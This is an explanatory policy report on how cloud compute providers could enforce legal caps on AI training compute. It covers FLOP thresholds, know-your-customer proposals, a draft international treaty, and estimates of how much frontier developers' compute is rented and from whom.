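# Cloud compute providers as enforcers of AI training limits

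## What a training limit is and who rents out the chips

A training limit is a legal cap on the amount of computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. So far such caps exist only in proposals. AI companies build their most capable systems by running thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months, and many of them rent those chips instead of owning them. If a government or a treaty set a cap, the companies that rent out chips could help enforce it by checking who their customers are, reporting very large jobs and refusing service to anyone over the limit.

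Governments have already tried to give cloud companies some of these duties, but mostly for another purpose. The US rules aim mainly to keep foreign rivals such as China from getting or using advanced chips. A training limit would bind everyone, including the American companies that train the largest models, so experience with the US rules applies only partly.

### How to measure compute

*Compute* means computing power, here that of the chips that train and run AI models. To train a model, a developer adjusts billions of numbers inside it, over and over, until its output improves. Nearly all of that work consists of multiplications and additions. One such operation on numbers with a fractional part is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and the size of a training run is the total FLOP it uses. (Chip makers also write "FLOPS" for operations *per second*. That is a speed, and it differs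 from a FLOP count as kilometres per hour differ from kilometres.)

Chip speeds are usually compared with that of the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022. Nvidia lists it at 1,979 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips two of every four values because they are zero. Without sparsity, the speed is half that, about 989 trillion operations a second, according to a table by the vendor Spheron. Estimates of training time should start from the lower number.

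US export controls use their own unit, *total processing performance* (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the operation. The regulations, as quoted by the Compute Law Blog, define it as twice the number of "multiply-accumulate" steps times the bit length, since each step is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). With 8-bit numbers, the chip is twice as fast but the bit length is half, so the TPP is the same.

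The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, made total processing performance (TPP) one of its three tests for controlled chips in October 2023, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In January 2026, BIS moved to case-by-case review of exports to China for certain chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth (Federal Register, 2026). An H100 is below both thresholds. These rules are aimed at foreign rivals and are based on what a chip can do, while a training limit has to be based on how somebody actually used it.

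Data centres hold many kinds of chip, so totals need a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from an AI research group, uses H100-equivalents (H100e). For each type of chip, it divides the peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

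### Limits and reporting thresholds

A run above a training limit is illegal, while one above a *reporting threshold* is legal but triggers duties such as notifying a regulator or publishing a safety plan. People often quote the two kinds of number side by side, which makes existing law look much closer to a training limit than it is.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, compares eight proposed agreements, four of which give figures for a cap on training runs. One sets the cap at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27, a thousandfold range. Three of the four also set a lower threshold above which a developer would need a licence or be monitored.

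The strictest numbers match those of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor it from 10^22. The paper sets the cap slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. It would also cap further training of models that existed before the treaty at 10^23 FLOP, since nobody can recall a model already released for download.

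The best-known compute figures in law are all reporting thresholds. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to tell the government about their plans, security measures and safety tests for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 (Federal Register, 2023). The order did not prohibit training at either level. It is no longer in force, but California adopted the 10^26 threshold in Senate Bill 53 (DLA Piper, 2025). Under that law, developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report when they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. These duties are already in effect, according to the National Law Review.

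The European Union's figure is ten times lower. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless the developer can show otherwise. The developer has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The threshold is unchanged after this year's amendments to the Act, according to the European Commission's text as of 27 July 2026 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to raising it (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

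On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP is still lawful.

For an enforcer, reporting rules and training caps differ mostly in timing. A developer who misses a reporting deadline can still file the report, but once a developer has finished training a model that breaks a cap, late paperwork can't undo it. Someone therefore has to notice the run while it is going on or, preferably, before it starts.

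The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training that shape a model's behaviour) toward the total. A developer could do the original training with one cloud company and the later rounds with another, and neither company would know the total.

### From operations to chips and days

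A cloud company does not sell FLOP. It sells chips for a period of time, so a cap has to translate into those terms. Chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, and 40% of peak speed is a reasonable working figure. At that rate an H100 delivers about 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes 10,000 chips about 290 days, or 100,000 chips about 29 days. The same arithmetic gives these times for the caps and thresholds above:

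| Size of run | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 80 years | 8 years | 290 days |

Newer chips and training with 8-bit numbers would shorten all of these times. The times also depend on the assumed efficiency. The treaty's drafters estimate that 16 H100s need around a week to reach its monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which is right if the chips run at their full 16-bit peak. At 40% of that peak, they need about 18 days.

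The lower the cap, the more customers a provider would have to watch. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 70 million chip-hours. In April 2026 an H100 cost between $1.65 and $6.88 an hour, depending on the seller, according to CodeSOTA's *H100 SXM. Specs, benchmarks, $/hr* (2026). At those prices, the run would cost about $115 million to $480 million before any bulk discount. Few customers spend that much. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs a hundredth as much, which many start-ups and university consortia can afford. If the cap were set at that level, a provider could not identify the relevant customers by the size of their invoices alone.

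A rule that applies only to training runs above both a size and a speed threshold can miss a large run on a slower cluster. Executive Order 14110 called for cloud companies to report foreign customers' training runs. Its interim definition covered only runs that both exceeded 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster, within a single data centre, capable of 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that speed would take about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak, or half as many at 8 bits. A foreign customer who rented 10,000 H100s for ten months would have passed the size threshold but stayed far below the speed threshold.

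### Who rents out chips, and how

A *compute provider* is a company that rents AI chips to others. The *hyperscalers*, the largest data-centre owners, are Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. All except Meta run a cloud business. *Neoclouds* such as CoreWeave are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. *Resellers* rent capacity from one company and rent it out to another. US rules call the product *infrastructure as a service* (IaaS), meaning raw computing capacity on which customers run their own software.

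The customers in these contracts are the *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable models. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind presumably uses mostly its parent company's chips. If so, the provider and the developer are part of the same company, which has an obvious motive to overlook its own breaches.

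What a provider controls depends on the form of the rental.

With **hourly instances**, the customer rents single machines, or parts of them, and pays by the second or the hour. The provider decides which machines to assign and whether a fast network connects them, and it can withdraw them at any time. But it gets little warning of a customer's plans, and a customer may hold several accounts.

To rent a reserved cluster, a customer books a block of connected machines for days or months. Large-scale training needs this arrangement because the chips must exchange data constantly. Before the job begins, the provider can calculate from the booking alone the most computation the customer could do in that period.

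**Whole sites.** One customer takes an entire data centre, often one that the provider built for it. Oracle's Stargate sites for OpenAI are the best-known example. The provider still runs the machines and has no doubt about who is using them. Its difficulty is commercial: if it shuts the customer out, the building earns nothing. (A landlord who supplies only the building and the power to a tenant with its own chips is not a compute provider in the sense used here.)

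When computing capacity is resold, the company that runs the machines can switch them off but may know only the reseller's name, while the reseller knows the customer but may not control the hardware. Resellers include large companies such as Microsoft, which rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers. To address this gap, Executive Order 14110 called for rules requiring US providers to cut off any foreign reseller that did not report its customers' large training runs.

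### Why a provider looks like a useful enforcer

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for giving providers this job. A provider knows who pays, can see how much they use and can switch them off. It holds customers' names, bank details and the internet addresses from which they log in, although a determined customer can fake much of that. Usage is far harder to fake, because the provider's own billing system records the number of chips and the hours. The provider can multiply these by the chips' speed and a plausible efficiency to get an upper bound on the size of any single training run. It doesn't need to see the customer's code or data, which it normally cannot inspect. Power draw and network traffic offer further clues about the kind of job. Providers already suspend accounts routinely. There are far fewer companies with enough chips for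 frontier training than there are banks, so a regulator would have few to supervise.

All of this describes what a provider could do with an ordinary customer. Whether it would work against a customer with a strong reason to evade a cap depends on several questions of fact:

- How much frontier training takes place on rented chips, and how many companies would have to cooperate?
- Can a provider tell a large training run from other heavy use when the customer is trying to disguise it?
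- What happens when a customer splits one run among several sites or several providers, each part below the cap?
- Do governments have the legal power to impose these duties, at home and on chips in other countries?
- How have customers who were barred from renting chips obtained them anyway, and who caught them?
- Will a provider act against a customer that brings in much of its revenue?
- Banks have long had a duty to "know their customer" (KYC), which means establishing who a customer is and who ultimately owns it. How much crime has that stopped, and at what cost?

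## Designs for enforcement through the provider

Researchers have designed systems close to a training cap enforced by cloud companies, mainly to let governments see who trains large models. They describe in detail how a provider would check a customer, including which documents it would ask for, but write much less about what happens once a customer exceeds a limit. Nearly all of this work is argument, supported by a few interviews.

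### Checking who the large customers are

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that US cloud companies treat large AI customers roughly as banks treat account holders. They were concerned that Chinese companies that could not buy controlled American chips could still rent them over the internet, and that the US government knew little about who was training the most capable models domestically. They did not propose a cap on training. They also opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud access, which a bill in Congress had proposed, because rentals are easier to control than exported chips, which can't be recalled once sold, while a provider can end a rental at any time.

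Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had already called for know-your-customer rules in AI in May 2023, and the company's report *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* included them. Egan and Heim see this support as an advantage. They also warn that a new regulator would know far less than the companies it oversees, and would need outside experts to keep those companies from controlling it.

They define a provider broadly, as anyone who gives others access to computing power. In practice that mostly means cloud companies, but the definition can also cover firms that use large numbers of their own chips.

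The checks would start at a threshold of total FLOP. The proposed threshold is the training compute of the leading models of the day, which were then GPT-4 and Claude 2. Crossing it would be legal and would only require the customer to prove its identity.

The provider would collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address and tax number, and the names of its directors, senior managers and board members. For key staff and every beneficial owner, it would collect full name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of an identity document. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner, which covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or holds at least 25% of it. Five partners with 20% each would not meet the ownership test, though they might still meet the control test. The provider would check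 these details against official registries, ask what the compute is for, and look into anyone the customer plans to sublet it to.

The provider would keep most of this information and report to the government only customers who fit a "high-risk" profile. These include customers who are on a sanctions list, have strong ties to a country of concern, have no clear source of money, or request far more compute than current leading models need. Only the last criterion concerns the size of the job. The others concern the customer's identity, which suits export controls. A well-known American company could go just over a training limit without meeting any of these criteria.

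A new unit in the Commerce Department would regularly review the threshold with industry, other agencies and foreign partners. The threshold could fall as training became more efficient, or rise if society learned to cope better with powerful models.

### Four roles for a provider

In 2024, Heim and colleagues widened the provider's job to four roles: *securer*, *record keeper*, *verifier* and *enforcer*.

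As a securer, the provider protects models and training data from theft. Most large providers already guard their buildings, machines and networks well enough to stop opportunists, but not a determined state's hackers. Security matters to a cap on training because anyone who steals a finished model does not need to train one.

Record-keeping rules would require little that is new, since providers already hold customer and billing data. According to interviews with six commercial providers, they often also log network traffic and how heavily each chip is used. A legal duty would mainly specify what they must keep and when a regulator may ask for it.

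Besides storing data, a verifier checks that customers are who they claim to be and that their jobs match what they declared. The team thinks identity checks are feasible if the provider concentrates on its few very large customers and is willing to go as far as commissioning intelligence reports on their owners. It is also fairly confident that providers could recognise large training runs from external signs, at least when nobody is disguising them.

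As an enforcer, the provider restricts customers' access to compute. Closing an account is easy and routine. The provider cannot currently block a particular model, because it would have to see the customer's code or data. Milder measures include slowing a job down, reducing the number of chips, and stopping one workload while a regulator investigates. The provider can also withhold chips until the customer proves that it has notified the government or holds an approval. Withholding chips is the most useful of these powers for a training limit because it works before the run begins.

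Heim and colleagues deliberately separate verification from enforcement. A provider might have to cut off a customer because of information the police have but it doesn't, and a violation the provider discovers might be better left to a prosecutor.

### One customer, from application to appeal

In this hypothetical example, a law caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP, and a company called Calder asks a provider for 20,000 H100s for 120 days. The steps come from the two papers, with additions where a cap needs something they don't specify.

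**Application.** Egan and Heim point out that customers must request orders of this size in advance because chips are scarce, and that contracts worth tens of millions of dollars go through a sales team. At 40% of peak speed, Calder's booking comes to about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is under the cap, so the provider can take the order.

The provider then checks who owns Calder. Calder supplies its documents, most of which its bank has presumably already seen. The provider finds that a holding company owns 60% of the shares, identifies the two people behind that company, and checks their names against official lists.

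**Declaration of purpose.** Calder declares that it will train several medium-sized models, none using more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The provider can then compare what it observes with this declaration.

It then monitors Calder's chip-hours. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. How soon those come depends heavily on what the provider assumes about efficiency:

| Assumed speed of Calder's chips | 50% of cap | 80% of cap | Cap reached |
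|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of 16-bit peak | day 72 | day 116 | day 145 |
| 40% of 8-bit peak | day 36 | day 58 | day 72 |
| 100% of 8-bit peak | day 15 | day 23 | day 29 |

Only the bottom row is a true upper limit, and no real training run comes near it. A provider that used the bottom row would stop lawful customers after a month. A provider that used the top row could miss a training run that used 8-bit numbers until it reached twice the legal limit.

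**Crossing the cap.** Calder asks for another 60 days. On the top row's assumption, it will reach 10^26 FLOP on day 145. This would hardly matter under Egan and Heim's scheme, because the provider ends access at the threshold only if the customer has not completed the identity checks, and Calder completed them at the start. Under a cap, the provider has to ask whether a single model used all that compute.

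Calder may have a good answer. Developers run many trials before and around the final training run, and Egan and Heim estimate that total use could be two to four times what the final run takes. By that estimate, a customer billed for 10^26 FLOP would have used between 2.5 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train its largest model. This is precise enough to trigger an identity check, which takes an innocent customer an afternoon of paperwork, so a threshold that catches too many customers does little harm. It is a much worse basis for shutting a customer down.

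The provider therefore starts by warning the customer and asking for evidence, perhaps logs showing several separate runs. If the evidence is poor, the provider suspends the job and tells the regulator. If the regulator finds a breach, the provider terminates the contract.

**Appeal.** Heim and colleagues mention "a process for appeal and corrective action" but do not say who would hear the appeal or how fast. Speed would matter because 20,000 idle H100s cost roughly $0.8 million to $3.3 million a day at April 2026 rental prices, and someone would have to pay for them during the appeal. A pause need not destroy the work, since developers regularly save copies of a model during training. Calder could also use those copies to continue training with another provider after being cut off.

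### What a cap needs that the designs lack

Calder's case shows how much a government would have to add before a scheme of this kind could enforce a cap.

Each customer needs a running total of compute, tied to the beneficial owner so that a new account or subsidiary does not reset it. Egan and Heim's count of chip-hours partly meets this need. But a cap applies to a training run, while the count covers everything a customer does, including running finished models for the public. A popular AI service could pass 10^26 FLOP without training anything. The customer would need an accepted way to prove what share of the total was used for something other than training, and the regulator would have to decide how long the count runs.

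Providers would also have to share information about their customers, or Calder could rent half its chips from a competitor. Egan and Heim note that antitrust law limits what rivals may tell one another about their customers. They take some hope from a 2014 statement by US competition authorities that sharing data on cyber threats was unlikely to be a problem. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies identify the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. To enforce a cap, somebody would then have to add up those customers' use. A regulator could do this if every provider sent in its totals, but it would then receive data on many customers who had done nothing wrong, which both papers try to avoid.

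Heim and colleagues think that splitting a run among providers would be hard. A new generation of models usually takes about ten times the compute of the last, so if the threshold were just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten large providers to keep each share below it. This argument is reasonable for a threshold at the frontier but much weaker for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because each share would cost only about $1 million to $5 million and far more companies could supply it.

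To enforce a cap on training, providers would also need a duty to refuse jobs that exceed it. In Egan and Heim's scheme, the government could order a provider to pause or stop serving a customer who breaks the rules, and a separate export rule would bar sales of large-scale compute to companies on a US blacklist. Neither would require a provider to turn away an ordinary customer because its job is too big. Heim and colleagues say the government would have to set rules on when a developer may have compute at a given scale, establish channels between providers and regulators, and divide authority clearly. The duty to refuse should take effect when the customer books compute, and the provider should check again whenever the customer asks for more chips or time.

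Some companies train AI on their own chips. Egan and Heim treat including them as an option for further study, while Heim and colleagues insist that a developer must not escape oversight by calling its use "internal". They see a conflict of interest in such companies, and much the same incentive to collude between close partners such as Microsoft and OpenAI, or Amazon and Anthropic. Their remedies include a whistleblower scheme, licences for providers, direct inspection, and antitrust action to loosen the closest partnerships. Most of these rely on outside inspectors to do the checking intended for an independent provider.

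### What draft agreements ask of data centres

Proposals for an international halt start from that inspector. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an early draft that Andrea Miotti co-wrote, made a worldwide limit on compute its main provision. The fullest version is the November 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of a treaty governments could sign.

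*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with its own technical agency. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a facility that the government has declared to the agency. Each government would file a register of these clusters, update it every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before any chips moved.

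Private companies could keep their data centres. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger building and use them remotely, which the drafters consider a light burden because cloud customers already work that way.

A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. The agency could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the results looked worrying.

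The company running the data centre would declare what its chips are doing, and the agency could check this by installing cameras, measuring power and network traffic, and rerunning declared jobs to see whether the results match. The agency could also require slow connections between chips, which would let the company run existing models but leave it barely able to train new ones. If the agency could not establish what a group of chips was doing, the company would have to switch them off. In Calder's design, by contrast, the provider must keep serving its customer until it finds grounds to stop.

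The draft goes this far because a treaty requires more trust than a domestic scheme, in which a government only has to trust its own cloud companies. Under a treaty, the Chinese government has to trust that an American company, subject to American law, is not helping the American government to cheat, and the American government has to trust Chinese companies in the same way. A provider's records can't establish this, even if its staff are honest.

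Customers in countries outside the agreement could still rent chips in member countries under the same monitoring, although members could also deny them access. The draft lists "governing through the cloud" among the measures governments could set up today to prepare for a later agreement.

Officials would begin inspecting large cloud companies almost immediately. Under the schedule in an appendix, they would monitor every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and every cluster above 100 by day 100. The appendix allows two years to find the smallest clusters, which is inconsistent with the main text's 120-day deadline for all clusters. The drafters also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

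### Cost, flight and ageing thresholds

Egan and Heim respond to concerns about cost by arguing that their scheme would affect only a few customers of a few rich providers. By the estimate they use, GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, and anyone who can spend that much can afford the paperwork. Heim and colleagues worry that compliance could keep smaller providers out of the market and strengthen the hyperscalers, and they suggest shared tools and standards to reduce this effect.

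The reply is convincing for a threshold at the frontier but less so for lower ones. At April 2026 rental prices, a run at the draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP costs roughly $12,000 to $48,000. Many university groups spend that much, and under the draft each such run would need two inspectors' signatures.

Customers might also rent from a provider in a country with looser rules. Egan and Heim accept that the United States could not enforce limits alone for long. They count on its large share of the cloud market to give it time to reach agreements with allies, backed by the threat of withholding chips. Heim and colleagues develop this into a club whose members get advanced chips in return for supervising them. They admit that the club could hurt the American chip industry, and that it would work only while the United States and its partners stay ahead in making chips.

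MIRI gives a similar answer on a larger scale. Countries outside the agreement would receive no advanced chips or the machines to make them, and their existing hardware would wear out and become outdated. Citizens of member countries could not legally assist banned research anywhere. The plan is credible if both the United States and China join, because they and their allies control nearly every step of production. It does little for a single country that adopts a cap on its own. MIRI thinks a halt by the leading country alone would most likely fail, because the runner-up would catch up and continue.

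Compute thresholds also become less effective as algorithms improve. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, better algorithms have historically cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold each year. After four years at that rate, a developer could match today's 10^26 FLOP model with about an eightieth of the compute. The draft agreement's exemption for small clusters would also allow more capable models over time. Sixteen H100s need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP under the paper's optimistic assumptions, but after three more years of such progress they could produce an equally capable model in about four weeks.

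Egan and Heim propose reviewing the threshold regularly and lowering it when necessary. That handles steady progress, but not a sudden jump. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut training compute about sevenfold on its own. Lowering the threshold also brings in more and smaller customers, so the reply about cost no longer holds. The draft lets the agency's head change thresholds immediately for 30 days if delay would be dangerous, but it relies mainly on banning research that reduces the compute needed for training, which its drafters call controversial and normally a bad idea.

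Heim and colleagues would prefer to supplement the FLOP count with other signs of risk, such as the kind of training data or the model's design. A cloud company cannot currently see either without looking at its customer's code or data.

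## How much frontier compute is rented, and from whom

All of these designs work best when the provider and the developer are separate companies. At the end of 2025, that was true of roughly half the compute used by the five best-equipped American developers. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all their compute. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX) mostly used chips owned by their parent companies.

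No developer publishes a full inventory of its chips, so these figures are estimates, most of them by Epoch AI. They matter mainly for a general training limit, which would have to bind American developers. The small Chinese share is more relevant to export controls.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100s, a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of that came from TPUs, which Google designs itself, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rent abroad.

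Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips but does not publish how many each customer buys, so Epoch AI estimates this from company accounts. It calculates the total number of chips from Nvidia's revenue and average chip prices. Nvidia also tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, usually about half. Epoch divides that share among the companies using outside analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft and 9.3% to Meta.

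Epoch then compares the result with what each company says it spent on buildings and equipment. This comparison led it to raise Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2025 from 11% to about 13%, because at 11%, Nvidia chips would have taken a shrinking part of Meta's budget in a year when Meta was spending heavily on AI. Epoch counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves as belonging to those companies. Finally, it runs the calculation many times, varying the uncertain inputs, and reports the median result and a range.

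The estimate of the five companies' share is more reliable than the estimate of how that share has changed. Nvidia's own statements establish the largest part of the total fairly well. However, an earlier version of Epoch AI's estimate put the share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%, so revisions alone have moved the figures by three or four percentage points. Nvidia also said that its growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026 came mostly from customers outside the top five.

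These are also counts of chips sold, and a chip can take months to start running in a data centre after its sale is recorded. About 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million of them were running, depending on the delay.

### Who uses them

When OpenAI rents a chip from Microsoft, the ownership figures credit it to Microsoft. Epoch published a separate set of estimates in September 2026 for the compute each leading developer actually uses. These are the December 2025 figures from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), in millions of H100e:

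| Developer | Median | 90% interval | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The medians add up to 6.13 million, of which OpenAI and Anthropic account for 2.93 million, or 48%. If the true figures for these two were at the bottom of their intervals and those for the other three were at the top, the rented share would be 30%. In the opposite case it would be 64%. Both extremes are unlikely, but "about half" is as precise as the evidence allows. The estimates also leave out Chinese developers and the in-house AI teams at Microsoft and Amazon.

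Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows that the five estimates vary greatly in quality. The estimate for OpenAI is the best, because the company disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier, and Epoch converted that power into a number of chips. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion, gave 1.64 million H100e, which is close enough to the first estimate to support it.

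The figure for Anthropic relies on a leaked OpenAI memo that put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI is a rival, so it is not a neutral source. The figure can be partly checked against Project Rainier, the Indiana campus that Amazon reportedly built for Anthropic, which held about 470,000 H100e at the time. Anthropic also rented large numbers of chips elsewhere.

For DeepMind and Meta, the hard part is separating the frontier lab's compute from the rest of the company's. Google's finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to the cloud business in 2025. Epoch guesses how much of each half served DeepMind and estimates that the lab used 46% of Google's running chips, with a range from 32% to 67%. Meta uses much of its compute to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch assigns about half of Meta's total to the frontier lab and describes this estimate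 as "vibe-sy".

All these totals include work other than training. About half of OpenAI's 2025 compute went to research and training, and the other half went to serving users. Anthropic spent most of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 on research and development and less than a third on serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Epoch estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training runs that produced its models.

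The size of a developer's fleet doesn't show whether the developer is complying with a training cap. The research half of OpenAI's fleet, about 870,000 H100e, could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about five weeks if every chip worked on it at 40% of 16-bit peak speed. The same chips could instead spend a whole year on thousands of experiments, all far below the cap.

The five developers probably used less than half of the AI compute running worldwide. The rest went to recommendation systems, smaller developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, and work on images, biology and robotics. A provider looking for training runs over the limit would have these users as customers too.

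### Developers with no outside landlord

Clusters that developers own themselves are the largest gap in enforcement through cloud companies. By the medians above, about 52% of the five developers' compute belonged to groups that had little need to rent. If a law required only sellers of cloud services to identify customers and refuse bookings, those duties would not apply when Google, Meta and SpaceX trained on their own chips.

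Meta is the clearest case of a developer whose training would not have involved a sale of computing services. It owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and had no cloud business. It trained Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, on 16,000 H100s. Later that year it built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

Google is a harder case because it is both a provider and a developer, in the same buildings. A duty on cloud sales would cover the TPUs it rents to Anthropic but perhaps not identical machines running DeepMind's next model. Google's accounts don't separate the two roles cleanly either, because Google Cloud's half of the compute includes much of the work of serving Gemini, DeepMind's family of models, to businesses. If the law exempted internal use, Google would have some freedom to choose which chips counted as internal.

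Lawmakers can close the gap by placing the reporting duty on anyone who operates a large cluster, whether or not they have customers, as the draft treaty does. Google would then be reporting on itself, so outside inspectors would again be needed.

However, these owners are few and easy to find. Epoch could estimate SpaceXAI's compute to within about 15% using information about two sites in Memphis. Hundreds of thousands of chips in one place are hard to hide, but what they are computing is easier to conceal.

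### Owners become landlords, and tenants look for their own sites

The division between renters and owners was shifting in 2026. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's older Memphis data centre, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of the newer Colossus 2. Google also rents from SpaceX. Counting those 300,000 H100e as rented by Anthropic instead of owned by SpaceXAI in the December 2025 figures would raise the rented share of the five developers' compute from 48% to 53%.

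The arrangement has since grown. Anthropic described it in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX on terms running into 2029, and expected to be paying about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, or about $37 billion a year. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) spreads Anthropic's guaranteed minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft evenly over the contracts, which gives a combined total of about $34 billion a year, though Anthropic may well spend more than the minimum. SpaceX was not a significant cloud seller a year earlier but has become one of Anthropic's largest compute suppliers, and a law that listed the established cloud companies by name would have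 missed it.

It could stop being a provider almost as fast as it became one, because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. A regulator would have to update its list of providers every month.

Meta, by contrast, has begun renting compute. In late 2025 it signed deals with CoreWeave ($14.2 billion), Google ($10 billion) and Nebius, another neocloud ($3 billion), and reportedly one with Oracle ($20 billion). Little of this capacity was running by the end of the year; Epoch's median estimate is 91,000 H100e. At full scale, the deals would cost $7 billion to $8 billion a year. Epoch assumes Meta pays $1.34 an hour per H100e, so that would rent about 600,000 to 680,000 H100e, compared with the roughly 890,000 of Meta's own that Epoch assigns to its frontier lab. A duty on cloud sellers could then apply to part of Meta's training. Epoch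 adds that Meta may start selling capacity itself.

Anthropic's November amendments to its filing are the most detailed account of any developer's suppliers. Sean lists the minimum payments to the three big clouds. A November note by Nick Patience gives the figures for the two neoclouds in the table, and *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives those for Akamai.

| Supplier to Anthropic | Commitment | Terms |
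|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | to July 2033, owed whether used or not |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | cancellable from early 2027 |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | to April 2036, owed whether used or not |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | to June 2033, owed except for undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | depends on Nscale finding finance |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion | Anthropic may end it after a missed lease deadline |
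| Akamai | about $11.6 billion | Akamai disclosed it; Anthropic's prospectus does not name Akamai |

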